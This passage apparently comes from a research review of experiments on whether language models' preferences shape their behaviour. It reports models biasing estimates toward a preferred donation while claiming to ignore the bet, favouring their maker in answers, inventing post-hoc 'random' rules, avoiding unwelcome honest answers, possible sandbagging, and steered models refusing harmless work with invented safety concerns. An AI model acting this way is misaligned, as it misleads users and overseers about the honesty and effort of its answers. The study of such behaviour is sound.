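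The models often declined to give advice, and the software then repeated the question up to 100 times. All five models tended to need more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between the preference ranking and the ranking by number of attempts. For the quarter of recipients they ranked highest, three of the models almost always explained a refusal by saying that the donation was a personal decision. They gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals for the quarter they ranked lowest, and were much more likely to say that they had to stay neutral.

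The third kind of behaviour was performance on tasks. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from a benchmark called BoolQ. In the prompt, the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient if the answers were correct. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Another tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but its correlation of −0.24 on the main set of questions did not meet the study's threshold for significance. The negative correlation was significant on a smaller set. The other two models showed no clear relationship.

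The correlation was 0.64, but that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipient to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation could be strong because the researchers averaged over thousands of questions for each recipient, which removed most of the noise. Similarly, a study that averaged the lengths of thousands of abstracts for each cause might find a very strong correlation between preference and length even if the model wrote only three more words for a preferred cause.

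Some models also refused BoolQ questions, and the pattern again differed between models. When a less preferred recipient would benefit, one model refused more often and was more likely to say that answering would be cheating. The model with the negative correlation for accuracy refused more often when a recipient it preferred would benefit. A simple tendency to help the causes a model ranks highly doesn't explain these differences.

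Slama and colleagues found no significant differences on longer tasks. They gave the models a computer with web search and asked them to complete 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 computer-security challenges from Cybench. Each task was for the benefit of one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients, with five runs for each.

This part of the study could only have detected fairly large effects. Each side of the comparison had 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs. If we treat the runs as independent and assume that about half succeeded, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. It would almost certainly have missed a difference as small as the 0.6 points that one model showed on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues advise caution about the null results on these tasks.

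Slama and colleagues were interested more broadly in sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on purpose. They tested a precondition for it, which is that preferences affect a model's behaviour at all when nobody has asked the model to act on them. In the abstract on the institute's website, they state that they didn't measure sandbagging directly.

### Answers that decide who benefits

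*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's answer decided who would benefit, whereas a model that writes an essay for a prize can only improve its chances of winning. The user asked for an estimate that is hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a bet with a friend depended on it. If the estimate was above a threshold, the user would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second prompt swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so the estimates of a model unaffected by the bet should favor the good cause half of the time.

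Betley and colleagues measured the effect as

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

which is 0 for an unaffected model and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

The prompt called for the most accurate estimate, and the Claude models usually claimed in their reasoning to be giving one. In one case, only an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 54 million spots, then 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, while repeatedly claiming to ignore the bet. It then answered 36 million. Some other models, including versions of Qwen and Gemini, often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were aiming for an estimate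 that would help the good cause.

Models in this experiment also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold, probably because they kept revising an unwelcome number and stopped sooner when the number was welcome. If so, someone who took a long chain of reasoning as a sign that the model liked where it was heading would get the model's preference backwards.

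The bias persisted when the bet was about a donation to UNICEF rather than to an unspecified "good cause". It was at or near its highest when the bet decided only whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so concern for the world can't be the whole explanation. A tendency to please the user may also have contributed. In another version, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, and Claude models still favoured the user, though by less than they had favoured the good cause.

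Betley and colleagues also tested whether models are loyal to the company that made them. They asked models for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and mentioned in passing that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

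Such a bias can affect what an answer contains. In one experiment, a user asked for research papers about career decisions while choosing between an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but less interesting offer from another. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a study which argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is useful to someone considering a less interesting offer. It cited the study in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also tended to describe the study as a stronger reason to leave when the offer came from Anthropic. Counting words would not reveal either difference, since the model could have cited a different study at equal length.

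The bias also affected choices that the model was supposed to make at random. A group of friends asked models to pick one of two weekend activities at random, and Betley and colleagues compared the picks with scores that the model had given the activities in other conversations. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When GPT-5.5 had a tool that returned the current time, it could have fixed a rule in advance, such as taking the first option if the last digit was even, but it often invented the rule after seeing the time, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14, perhaps because heads for the first option is too obvious a rule to change afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

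The weekend-activities test is the most convincing evidence that preferences are involved, because the researchers measured those preferences separately. Even in that test, a model's scores mostly agreed with its view of what would be good for the user. In the bet and most of the company tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the value from the same answers it was supposed to explain. They acknowledge that this can lead them to attribute the wrong value to a model.

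### Trying again when a payment fails

Betley and colleagues also ran a small exploratory experiment on effort, which is probably the best evidence that preferences affect it. They gave models a Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send a small payment to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, so the researchers could count how many times a model tried before it gave up.

In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a $10 donation. Across recipients, the correlation between this rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, and harder than when the researchers named the same recipients. In 68% of the runs where it could choose, Gemini continued to the 300-turn limit, making about 149 attempts.

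The correlations are much larger than any Zhou and Ackerman found, but far less certain, because there were only about 16 recipients. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, so there may be no relationship at all.

Caution is another possible explanation. All three models refused to send money to a charity that the prompt linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 nearly always refused to pay American political campaigns. The researchers excluded refusals, but a model with mild doubts about a recipient might try once or twice and then accept the error as a reason to stop. This would look like less effort, even though the model was close to refusing. An experiment could avoid this problem by using only recipients that no model refuses to pay.

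### Why a preferred prize made so little difference

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured don't motivate the models. Several other explanations could account for this result, and the study's controls address some better than others.

The easiest explanation to rule out is that the judges missed real differences. The same panel reliably detected the effect of the appeal to work hard, and it detected a difference between roles when the texts hardly differed in length. The appeal made texts longer, so the judges may have preferred those texts partly for their length, but it also improved translations, which didn't differ in length. Word counts, which don't depend on judges, also show almost no effect of the promised outcome.

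Adding a preferred outcome to an ordinary prompt didn't produce better texts, and the resulting texts won 48.6% of comparisons with those from the ordinary prompt. The models probably weren't already doing their best for every outcome, because adding an appeal to work hard did improve the texts.

This control doesn't carry over to other kinds of task. Zhou and Ackerman also tried a benchmark of programming problems, on which the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that urging models to do their best didn't improve their scores on this benchmark, or on sets of difficult science and mathematics questions. If a direct appeal can't raise the score, the test can't show whether a promised prize increases effort. BoolQ may have the same problem, since the models already answered close to 90% of the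 questions correctly.

Low statistical power is a problem for Slama and colleagues' longer tasks, but less so for the writing experiment. Zhou and Ackerman checked whether a wider utility gap between the two outcomes made the preferred one more likely to win. Each extra point in the gap multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14). The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps did have the highest win rate, at 57.3%. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this came entirely from the prizes that were policies, and that it seems to reflect worse texts for policies the model disliked rather than better ones for policies it liked.

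It is harder to know whether the models believed the prize was real. A sponsor who saves pandas if an essay on bike lanes wins is not very plausible, and a model that doesn't believe the story has no reason to work harder. In reply, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the texts. When the researchers let the models reason first, they rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning, and the preferred outcomes still made no difference to the essays.

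The argument from harmful outcomes isn't decisive, because developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, and that training could apply even to a story the model doesn't believe, just as many models refuse to write such material for a novel. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that belief matters to some extent, because a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias in the bet about giraffes. But most models recognised the original prompt as an attempt to manipulate them, and many of them still shifted their estimates. Disbelief could therefore weaken the effect of a promised outcome without reliably removing it.

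Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could override their preferences. A model that has learned to help every user as well as it can would work equally hard for a cause it ranks low, and its preferences would show only where the request leaves the answer open, as with advice about donations. This fits their results fairly well. Helpfulness training can't have made the models always do their best, because asking them to work hard still improved their writing. But it could have taught them to match their effort to the instructions and ignore the prize. Slama and colleagues propose testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training, which none of these studies did.

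Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most advanced models of the time. Betley and colleagues tested several of them and found clear effects, but they used different tasks, so we can't tell whether the models or the tasks made the difference. A straightforward next step would be to run the writing competition on Claude Opus 4.8, which was strongly biased in the bet and most sensitive to the recipient in the payment experiment.

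None of the controls addresses the possibility that the model didn't connect the prize with effort. In the competition, it didn't know how many others had entered or how much a better text would improve its chances. The appeal to work hard told it to write something better than an adequate text. Following that instruction shows that the model could write better, but not that it would think of doing so to win a prize. A researcher could test this by telling the model that a careful draft wins nine times out of ten and an ordinary one almost never does. If preferred outcomes still had no effect, the evidence that these preferences don't motivate the model would be considerably stronger.

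So far, that conclusion seems right about the quality and length of writing in the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, but too broad about preferences in general. The effects in these three studies are clearest where the model makes a decision that settles or directly advances an outcome: which recipient to recommend, whether to refuse, where to place an estimate, or whether to try a payment again. Writing an abstract involves no such decision about the beneficiary, so its length may be one of the least likely places for a preference to show.

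The harmful outcomes are an exception, since they shortened grant abstracts by 20 words and made them noticeably worse. Some models may hold back when their work would do harm but make no extra effort when it would do good. The shorter abstracts could also be a weak form of refusal that training produced directly. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing outcomes that a model ranks very low but that no developer would train it to reject, such as saving a single cockroach. In Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison, such outcomes made almost no difference.

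## Experiments in which the model chooses a task and carries it out

In experiments that promise a prize, the model does the same task whichever outcome it prefers. Letting the model choose its task is a more direct way to look for preferences. Wang and colleagues did this in August 2026 with 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4.

In three experiments, a model chose between tasks and then had to start on the one it chose. In the first, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions came from the website Quora. The third used GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments that OpenAI built to cover 44 occupations.

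Requiring the model to do the task it chooses gives the choice a consequence. A model that only has to state whether it would rather write metaphors or sort 160 words can give whichever answer sounds better. Wang and colleagues compare this requirement to incentive-compatible designs in economics, but the only stake here is the work itself, so carrying out the choice adds nothing if the model is indifferent to what it does next. The model also has to choose before it starts and can't switch halfway.

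### Disliking tedium or disliking length

A model that would rather convert 10 temperatures than 20 may dislike converting temperatures, or it may prefer to write less of anything. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues used both tedious and creative tasks. The tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

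Each trial gave the model a choice between *n* and 2*n* items of a single task, presented in random order. For most tasks *n* was 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, but for metaphors, which take more text, it ranged from 1 to 16. With 30 trials at each size, each model made 900 choices.

Twenty metaphors are much more text than twenty Roman numerals, so the number of items is a poor basis for comparing tasks. Wang and colleagues compared them by tokens instead. For each model and task they fitted

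P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₂ T)))

where T is the average number of tokens the model produced for the shorter version. Every doubling of T adds b to the expression in the inner brackets. If a = −4 and b = 0.5, for example, the model picks the shorter version 50% of the time at 256 tokens and 73% of the time at 1,024.

They then averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths and calculated

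gap = average P(shorter) for tedious tasks − average P(shorter) for creative tasks

Two models might both pick the shorter tedious list 80% of the time. If one also picks the shorter creative list 80% of the time, the gap between its two rates is 0, and it simply prefers less text. If the other picks the shorter creative list only 45% of the time, its gap is 0.35, which a general dislike of length can't explain.

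Most of the models avoided tedium in this sense, and more capable ones did so more strongly. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap had a correlation of 0.83 with a general index of capability. Among the nine that didn't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models chose both shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones. Among the non-reasoning models, the trend came mainly from the tedious tasks. With only nine models in each group, the exact correlations are uncertain.

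Position bias is unlikely to have created the gap. A model that always takes the first option gets the shorter list half the time for either kind of work, which pushes the gap towards zero. This could hide an aversion to tedium in models with a strong bias and so exaggerate the trend. But the trend was clearest among reasoning models, which had fairly small position biases elsewhere, averaging 94 Elo points on the Quora questions compared with 230 for models that don't reason.

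The models may also have been avoiding mistakes, which is harder to rule out. A list of 160 temperature conversions offers many chances for error, because each answer is either right or wrong and the models had to give it without showing their working. A weak metaphor isn't an error in the same way. A researcher could test this explanation with tedious work that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same sentence 160 times.

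Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with using tokens to measure effort. If each token spent on sorting takes more effort than each token spent on metaphor, then matching the tasks by tokens doesn't match them by effort. The gap would then show that models avoid effort rather than that they find some work dull. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations without an independent measure of effort.

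Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a preference about length. The model chooses whether to write *n* or 2*n* items, and its choice depends on the kind of writing. So when a model can decide how much work to do, the amount may reflect what it likes doing. It can rarely decide this in an ordinary request, because the user has already specified the amount, such as 20 clues or one abstract.

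A researcher could also use this design to measure how strongly a model avoids tedium, by offering 40 temperature conversions against a varying number of metaphors and finding the number at which the model picks each option half of the time. If a model would write 1,500 tokens of metaphors to avoid 400 tokens of conversions, the 1,100 extra tokens would serve the same purpose as the weights on the mink's door. Wang and colleagues offered only two amounts of the same task, so their data can't provide this measurement.

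### Questions that models pick and avoid

For the experiment with questions, Wang and colleagues selected 180 real questions by hand, 20 from each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and factual lookup. They added 20 questions they called "leisure" questions. To make these, they asked the models to write whatever they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a Quora-style question that could have prompted each piece. For an essay on mycology, for example, it wrote a question about what is so special about fungi.

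Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of real ones, often by hundreds of Elo points. Troubleshooting and explanations of concepts ranked next. All 20 models strongly avoided making ethical judgements and recommending products or services.

Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain this, since developers reward models for answering the kinds of questions people ask. The leisure questions weren't better written, either. The researchers gave them random slang, missing capitals and casual grammar to imitate Quora, and screened the real questions for grammatical mistakes. Models generally prefer well-written questions, so this difference should have worked against the leisure questions.

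"Leisure" may be too strong a word, though, because a model that answers a question about fungi is explaining a concept, which was already the kind of real question it preferred. The model might also just be picking the question whose answer it is most likely to produce anyway. That would count as a preference under this experiment's definition, but it would be weaker evidence of a value.

Wang and colleagues also labelled 514 questions for 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column converts some of these effects into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over a similar one without it.

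| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Could get a very helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Developers train models to avoid harmful or obscene questions, so that avoidance is unsurprising. The aversion to telling unwelcome truths is more interesting. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, where sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In their view, training has taught models not to flatter users openly, but the models still avoid questions that would require them to disappoint someone.

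This interpretation depends on labels that the 20 models produced themselves. Their agreement on whether an honest answer would be unwelcome was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main analysis used each model's own labels to explain its choices. Using the majority label instead gave the same overall pattern, but the effects from the two analyses correlated at only 0.64. Models avoided a question most strongly when they themselves had labelled its honest answer as unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues take as further support for their interpretation.

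They have a point, because a model's choice should depend on what it believes about a question, not on what other models believe. However, a model might also apply the label to questions it avoids for other reasons, such as being personal or upsetting. A matched pair would be a better test. The user could ask for an honest opinion of a poem that is good in one version and bad in the other. In each version, the model could choose between that request and an unrelated question.

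An ordinary user would probably not notice this aversion from the length of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues found that models write more when they tell a user that the user was in the wrong. So a model may give a longer answer to a question it would rather avoid than to one it likes, and ranking the two questions by answer length would then reverse its preference.

Models agreed less about the GDPval tasks than about the categories of questions. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for the GDPval sectors and 0.79 for the question categories. Most models preferred professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, retail and finance. A GDPval task is a long description with many features besides its industry, so models may avoid real-estate tasks because of the paperwork, for example, rather than the subject.

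### Capability, consistency and test awareness

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models chose more consistently, with fewer cycles in their choices between questions (r = −0.67), and had stronger preferences (r = 0.51). Most trends in the study kept the same direction when the researchers replaced their index of capability with any of six others.

Position bias weakens part of this result, because cycles come from the raw choices. A model that often picks whichever option comes first will produce cycles even if it has no opinion about the tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest bias, the correlation was still −0.60 on the questions but fell to −0.25 on the GDPval tasks, which could easily be chance. They prefer the unfiltered figures because, they argue, choices are inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how predictable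 a model is, but the filtered figures are more informative about what it values, since a habit of picking the first option doesn't reflect a preference about the work.

Test awareness affects some of these findings more than others. A model that suspects an experiment on its preferences might choose the leisure questions because they suit a thoughtful AI. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain this way, because choosing 10 conversions over 20 looks lazy, and a model trying to impress its testers would presumably take the longer list.

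### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also recorded what models did when they weren't given tasks to choose from. Each model wrote 20 pieces on anything it wanted and had 20 of the free-time sessions described earlier. The writing was quite uniform. A model that annotated the 400 pieces described the tone of 84% as contemplative, and the most common subject was memory. The models differed in what they did with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and other mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

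More capable models did more in both settings. The table shows how each measure correlated with capability across the 20 models, first on the main index and then on the six alternatives.

| Measure | Main index | Six other indices |
|---|---|---|
| Length of free essays | 0.43 (p = 0.06) | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Length of answers to questions | 0.07 (p = 0.77) | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Tool calls per free session | 0.65 (p < 0.01) | 0.56 to 0.65 |

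Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models avoid some tasks and put more effort into others. The length of ordinary answers hardly changed on the main index, so these models can't simply be wordier everywhere. But the trend in essay length narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance and nearly disappears on two of the other indices, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the length of a free essay.

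The result for tool calls is much firmer, but ability could explain much of it. A weak model that can't get the terminal to work will make few calls, even if it favours the activity. Stronger models also tended to use all ten turns, so some might have continued for longer with more turns. To separate ability from inclination, a researcher could record only sessions in which every tool call succeeded, or give all the models a tool simple enough for all of them to use.

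These comparisons are between models, so they can't show whether a given model writes more about the subjects it prefers. The released data include the models' answers, so anyone could compare the length of each model's answers with its ranking of the questions. However, a model answered a question only after choosing it, so its answers to unpopular questions come from the few trials in which the alternative was even less attractive. A fairer comparison would also have the model answer every question once without a choice.

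### Harder tasks and different beneficiaries

Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Task Preferences* summarizes the section on model preferences in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. According to the summary, Anthropic had models choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models, the best predictors of a choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, meaning complex tasks with room for independent exploration.

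If a model like Mythos Preview prefers difficult tasks, response length would be a less reliable measure of what it values. Difficult tasks take more tokens anyway, so length and preference would rise together even if liking a task did not make the model's responses longer.

Wang and colleagues point out that the system cards cover only Claude models and five features of a task, which do not include who benefits. *Social Priors*, published in October 2026, directly tested the effect of who benefits, using Qwen3-32B. It presented each of 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks in the frames described earlier, such as a user needing the result or nobody reading it. The prompt told the model to choose a task and complete it, but the researchers read its choice from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token. At that point, the model had the same information as one that would go on to do the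 task.

The original Qwen model preferred tasks that helped the user. Such a task had a utility 1.57 points higher than one that helped a third party, 2.82 higher than one the model did for its own interest and 2.94 higher than one with no beneficiary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would pick the user's task over these alternatives about 83%, 94% and 95% of the time, respectively. The researchers also corrected for position and tedium.

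They then trained copies of the model on invented documents about why people use AI. One copy's documents described users who mostly want to exploit others. Its preference for helping the user over a third party fell from 1.57 points to 0.15, or from an 83% chance of favoring the user to about 54%. Some of the change could be a side effect of training on invented documents, because every copy, including the one trained on documents about generous users, valued every kind of task less than the original did. But the copy trained on documents about exploitative users had the smallest preference for the user on all three comparisons. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo.

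A model's choice of task can depend on who benefits and on what it believes about them. Zhou and Ackerman found that the quality and length of writing hardly depended on these things, though they used different models. An experiment could test both choice and writing in one model. The model would first choose between two tasks that differ only in who benefits, and later do both in separate conversations. If it reliably chose to help the user but wrote just as much for a third party, its choices would reveal a preference that could not be detected from length.

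### Costs that fit a model's decisions

A ranking of tasks shows which option a model picks, but not what it would give up to get that option. Yamin and colleagues measured such trade-offs in the medical cases described earlier, this time letting the model defer. Suppose a false alarm loses 1 point, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the model puts the chance of illness at 20%. Diagnosing illness then loses 0.8 points on average (an 80% chance of losing 1), ruling it out also loses 0.8 (a 20% chance of losing 4), and deferring loses 0.5, so the model should defer. At a 60% chance of illness, the expected losses are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose illness.

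Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from decisions to costs. They allowed for some randomness by assuming that

P(action) is proportional to exp(−expected cost of the action)

and searched for the costs that made each model's decisions most probable. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one according to each set of costs.

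| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The researchers chose the fitted costs to match these same decisions, which gives those costs an advantage in this comparison. Part of the match is also easy to achieve, because in some conditions a model deferred almost every time. A deferral cost close to zero explains that but reveals little about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Even so, a few fitted costs describe most of the decisions, and the models' own accounts of their costs mostly describe them much less well.

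The last column, which matters more for the question of values, shows what happened when the prompt included a probability that the same model had given in a separate conversation. The model should have learned nothing new, yet it became more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. If a reminder of its own estimate can change the penalties a model appears to use, then penalties fitted under one prompt may not describe it under another, and they would not be stable enough to count as values by the definition used here.

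When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Researchers could use the same method to study effort. They could let a model choose how many sources to check before it answers, with a stated penalty for each check, and estimate how much accuracy it gives up to do less work. Asking the model how likely another check is to help would distinguish its beliefs from its preferences.

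### A preference inside the network

All of these experiments infer preferences from behaviour. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first had each model choose between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks and fitted a utility for every task. They then recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the end of each task's prompt. From these they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the task's utility:

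predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and w gives each activation a weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving x along it raises the predicted utility.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's fitted utilities and at 0.94 with Qwen's. They were nearly as good on whole topics left out of training, such as mathematics or fiction. A similar probe trained on a separate program's encoding of the text did worse, which suggests that the direction contains more than a description of the task.

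The researchers then changed the activations directly, a method known as steering. They added the direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, the chance of picking a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they added the direction to. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma play six personas with very different tastes, including a mathematician, a slacker who hates effort and a villain who enjoys cruelty. The villain's utilities had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the ordinary assistant. Yet the probe trained only on the assistant predicted the villain's utilities with a correlation of +0.24 when applied to the model's activations as it played the villain. Steering along the assistant's direction moved the average choice of the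 six personas from about 5% to 95%.

The personas therefore share part of whatever represents preference in Gemma, but how much they share is less clear. The conference version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the revised version claims only that some information transfers. The probe trained on the slacker predicted the other personas' choices worst, even though it predicted the slacker's own choices best. This might mean that Gemma represents avoiding effort somewhat differently from liking a subject, but one invented character is weak evidence.

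Other results limit what the direction can explain. In a pilot with ten pairs, the same kind of steering shifted Qwen's choices by at most about 6 percentage points. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe no longer predicted the model's choices. Removing the direction from Gemma left its choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs, so Gemma can choose without the direction even though a strong push along it can override the choice. The preference is probably spread over many directions.

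These results don't show whether steering changes the length or quality of an answer, because Gilg and colleagues judged steered text for coherence, stance and compliance, but not for length or quality. Their findings do suggest that the relationship wouldn't be simple. Steering Gemma strongly in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Strong positive steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65%, but also led it to refuse some ordinary work as beneath it. Refusals are often short, so steering in either direction could shorten the average answer.

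Weaker steering could test length more cleanly than any of the experiments so far. A researcher could use the abstract about the library's leaking roof, with a donation to a hospital if the abstract wins, and steer only the words that name the hospital. The researcher would first find a steering strength that reliably changes which beneficiary Gemma picks when it has a choice, without causing refusals or incoherent text, and then compare the length and quality of abstracts written with that steering, with no steering, and with steering in a random direction as a control. If steering changed the choice but not the abstracts, Gemma's preference between the beneficiaries would have no effect on how much it writes for them.

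## Experiments on staying in or leaving a conversation or task

In the task-choice experiments, a model had to choose before it started and couldn't switch partway through. Other researchers have offered models a way out of a conversation or task already under way, much as Deci's students could put the puzzle aside. Leaving seems more informative than a short answer, because the model chooses it over continuing. But a model may also leave because the prompt suggested it, or because it misunderstood the offer.

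### Three ways to offer an exit

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave the model three ways to leave a conversation. The first was a tool it could call at any time, and the second was a code word, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that it could write in its answer. The third was a "well-being check" that the researchers inserted after the model's answer, asking whether it wanted to continue or switch to a new conversation. They deleted the check and the model's reply to it before continuing.

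The researchers told the model in all three descriptions that its choice would not affect the current conversation. This was true, since they only recorded the choices, but inferring a preference from a choice requires that the subject believe the choice has consequences. Qwen3-8B seems to have understood what it was told, because it often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't need to worry about affecting the conversation.

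Three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B, continued real users' conversations with ChatGPT or the models behind it. They left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

These rates are probably too high. The earlier answers in each conversation came from another model, and in a separate test, models left more often after another model's answers than after their own. Ensign and colleagues estimate that this could have inflated the rates up to fourfold. Some exits were also misunderstandings. In 22% of the 8,319 conversations that Qwen left through the well-being check, it had mistaken the check for part of its task, such as more text to translate. After allowing for both problems, the researchers put the real range at 0.06% to 7%.

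The rate also depends on how long the conversations are, because the models had a chance to leave after every user message. If the chance of leaving is q at each message, the chance of leaving at some point in n messages is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of leaving at each message, it will leave about 2% of two-message conversations and almost 10% of ten-message ones. So if hospital staff have longer conversations with the model than shelter staff do, it will leave a larger share of the hospital conversations, even if it is equally willing to continue with both groups at every message.

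### How the offer changes the answer

To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues wrote 1,630 short prompts based on the situations in which Qwen had left a conversation. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. About 90% of the prompts were harmful requests, so these figures mostly describe how models react to such requests.

The order of the options mattered a great deal for some models. On 59 ordinary prompts that gave no obvious reason to leave, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when the well-being check mentioned leaving first, and 11% of the time when it mentioned continuing first. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this bias, because Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured one position on some of the prompts and the other on the rest.

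The researchers also varied the wording of the offer to leave. They had avoided the phrase "end the conversation" because they thought it might make models less likely to leave, but a similar phrase, "end this chat", raised the exit rate for some models and methods. Rewording the offer mostly changed how often models left and had little effect on the kinds of conversation they left. Switching between the tool, the code word and the check, however, substantially changed which prompts led a model to leave.

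Ensign and colleagues don't dismiss the models' preferences because of this sensitivity, since people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That is reasonable for preferences, which can be weak or specific to one situation. But a value has to show across different situations, and a tendency to leave that appears when the model is given a tool for leaving but disappears when it is given a code word doesn't meet that standard.

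### Leaving and refusing

A refusal leaves the conversation open, so the user can ask for something else. If models left only when they would also have refused, exits would add little to the evidence from refusals.

According to Ensign and colleagues, models left without refusing in 0% to 13% of the real conversations. Some of these figures are approximations. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so there is no answer to check for a refusal. For the tool and the code word, the researchers therefore ran each prompt again without an exit and multiplied

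P(no refusal) × P(leaving)

The formula treats refusing and leaving as independent. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time. The formula gives 25%, but if the model leaves on exactly the occasions when it would have refused, the true figure is zero.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, provide better evidence. Some reduced refusals in two Qwen models, as intended, but exits without a refusal rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Leaving is therefore not just another form of refusing. It could still come from safety training, because jailbreaks were among the situations in which models left anyway, and the jailbreak's own text may have caused the model to leave.

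Models can also refuse a request without leaving the conversation. They tended to do this when a user had planted a bomb in a crowded building and asked for help covering it up. Ensign and colleagues suggest that a model stays because it might still talk the user out of the attack. If so, staying may be evidence of what the model is trying to achieve, but it isn't evidence that the model likes the conversation.

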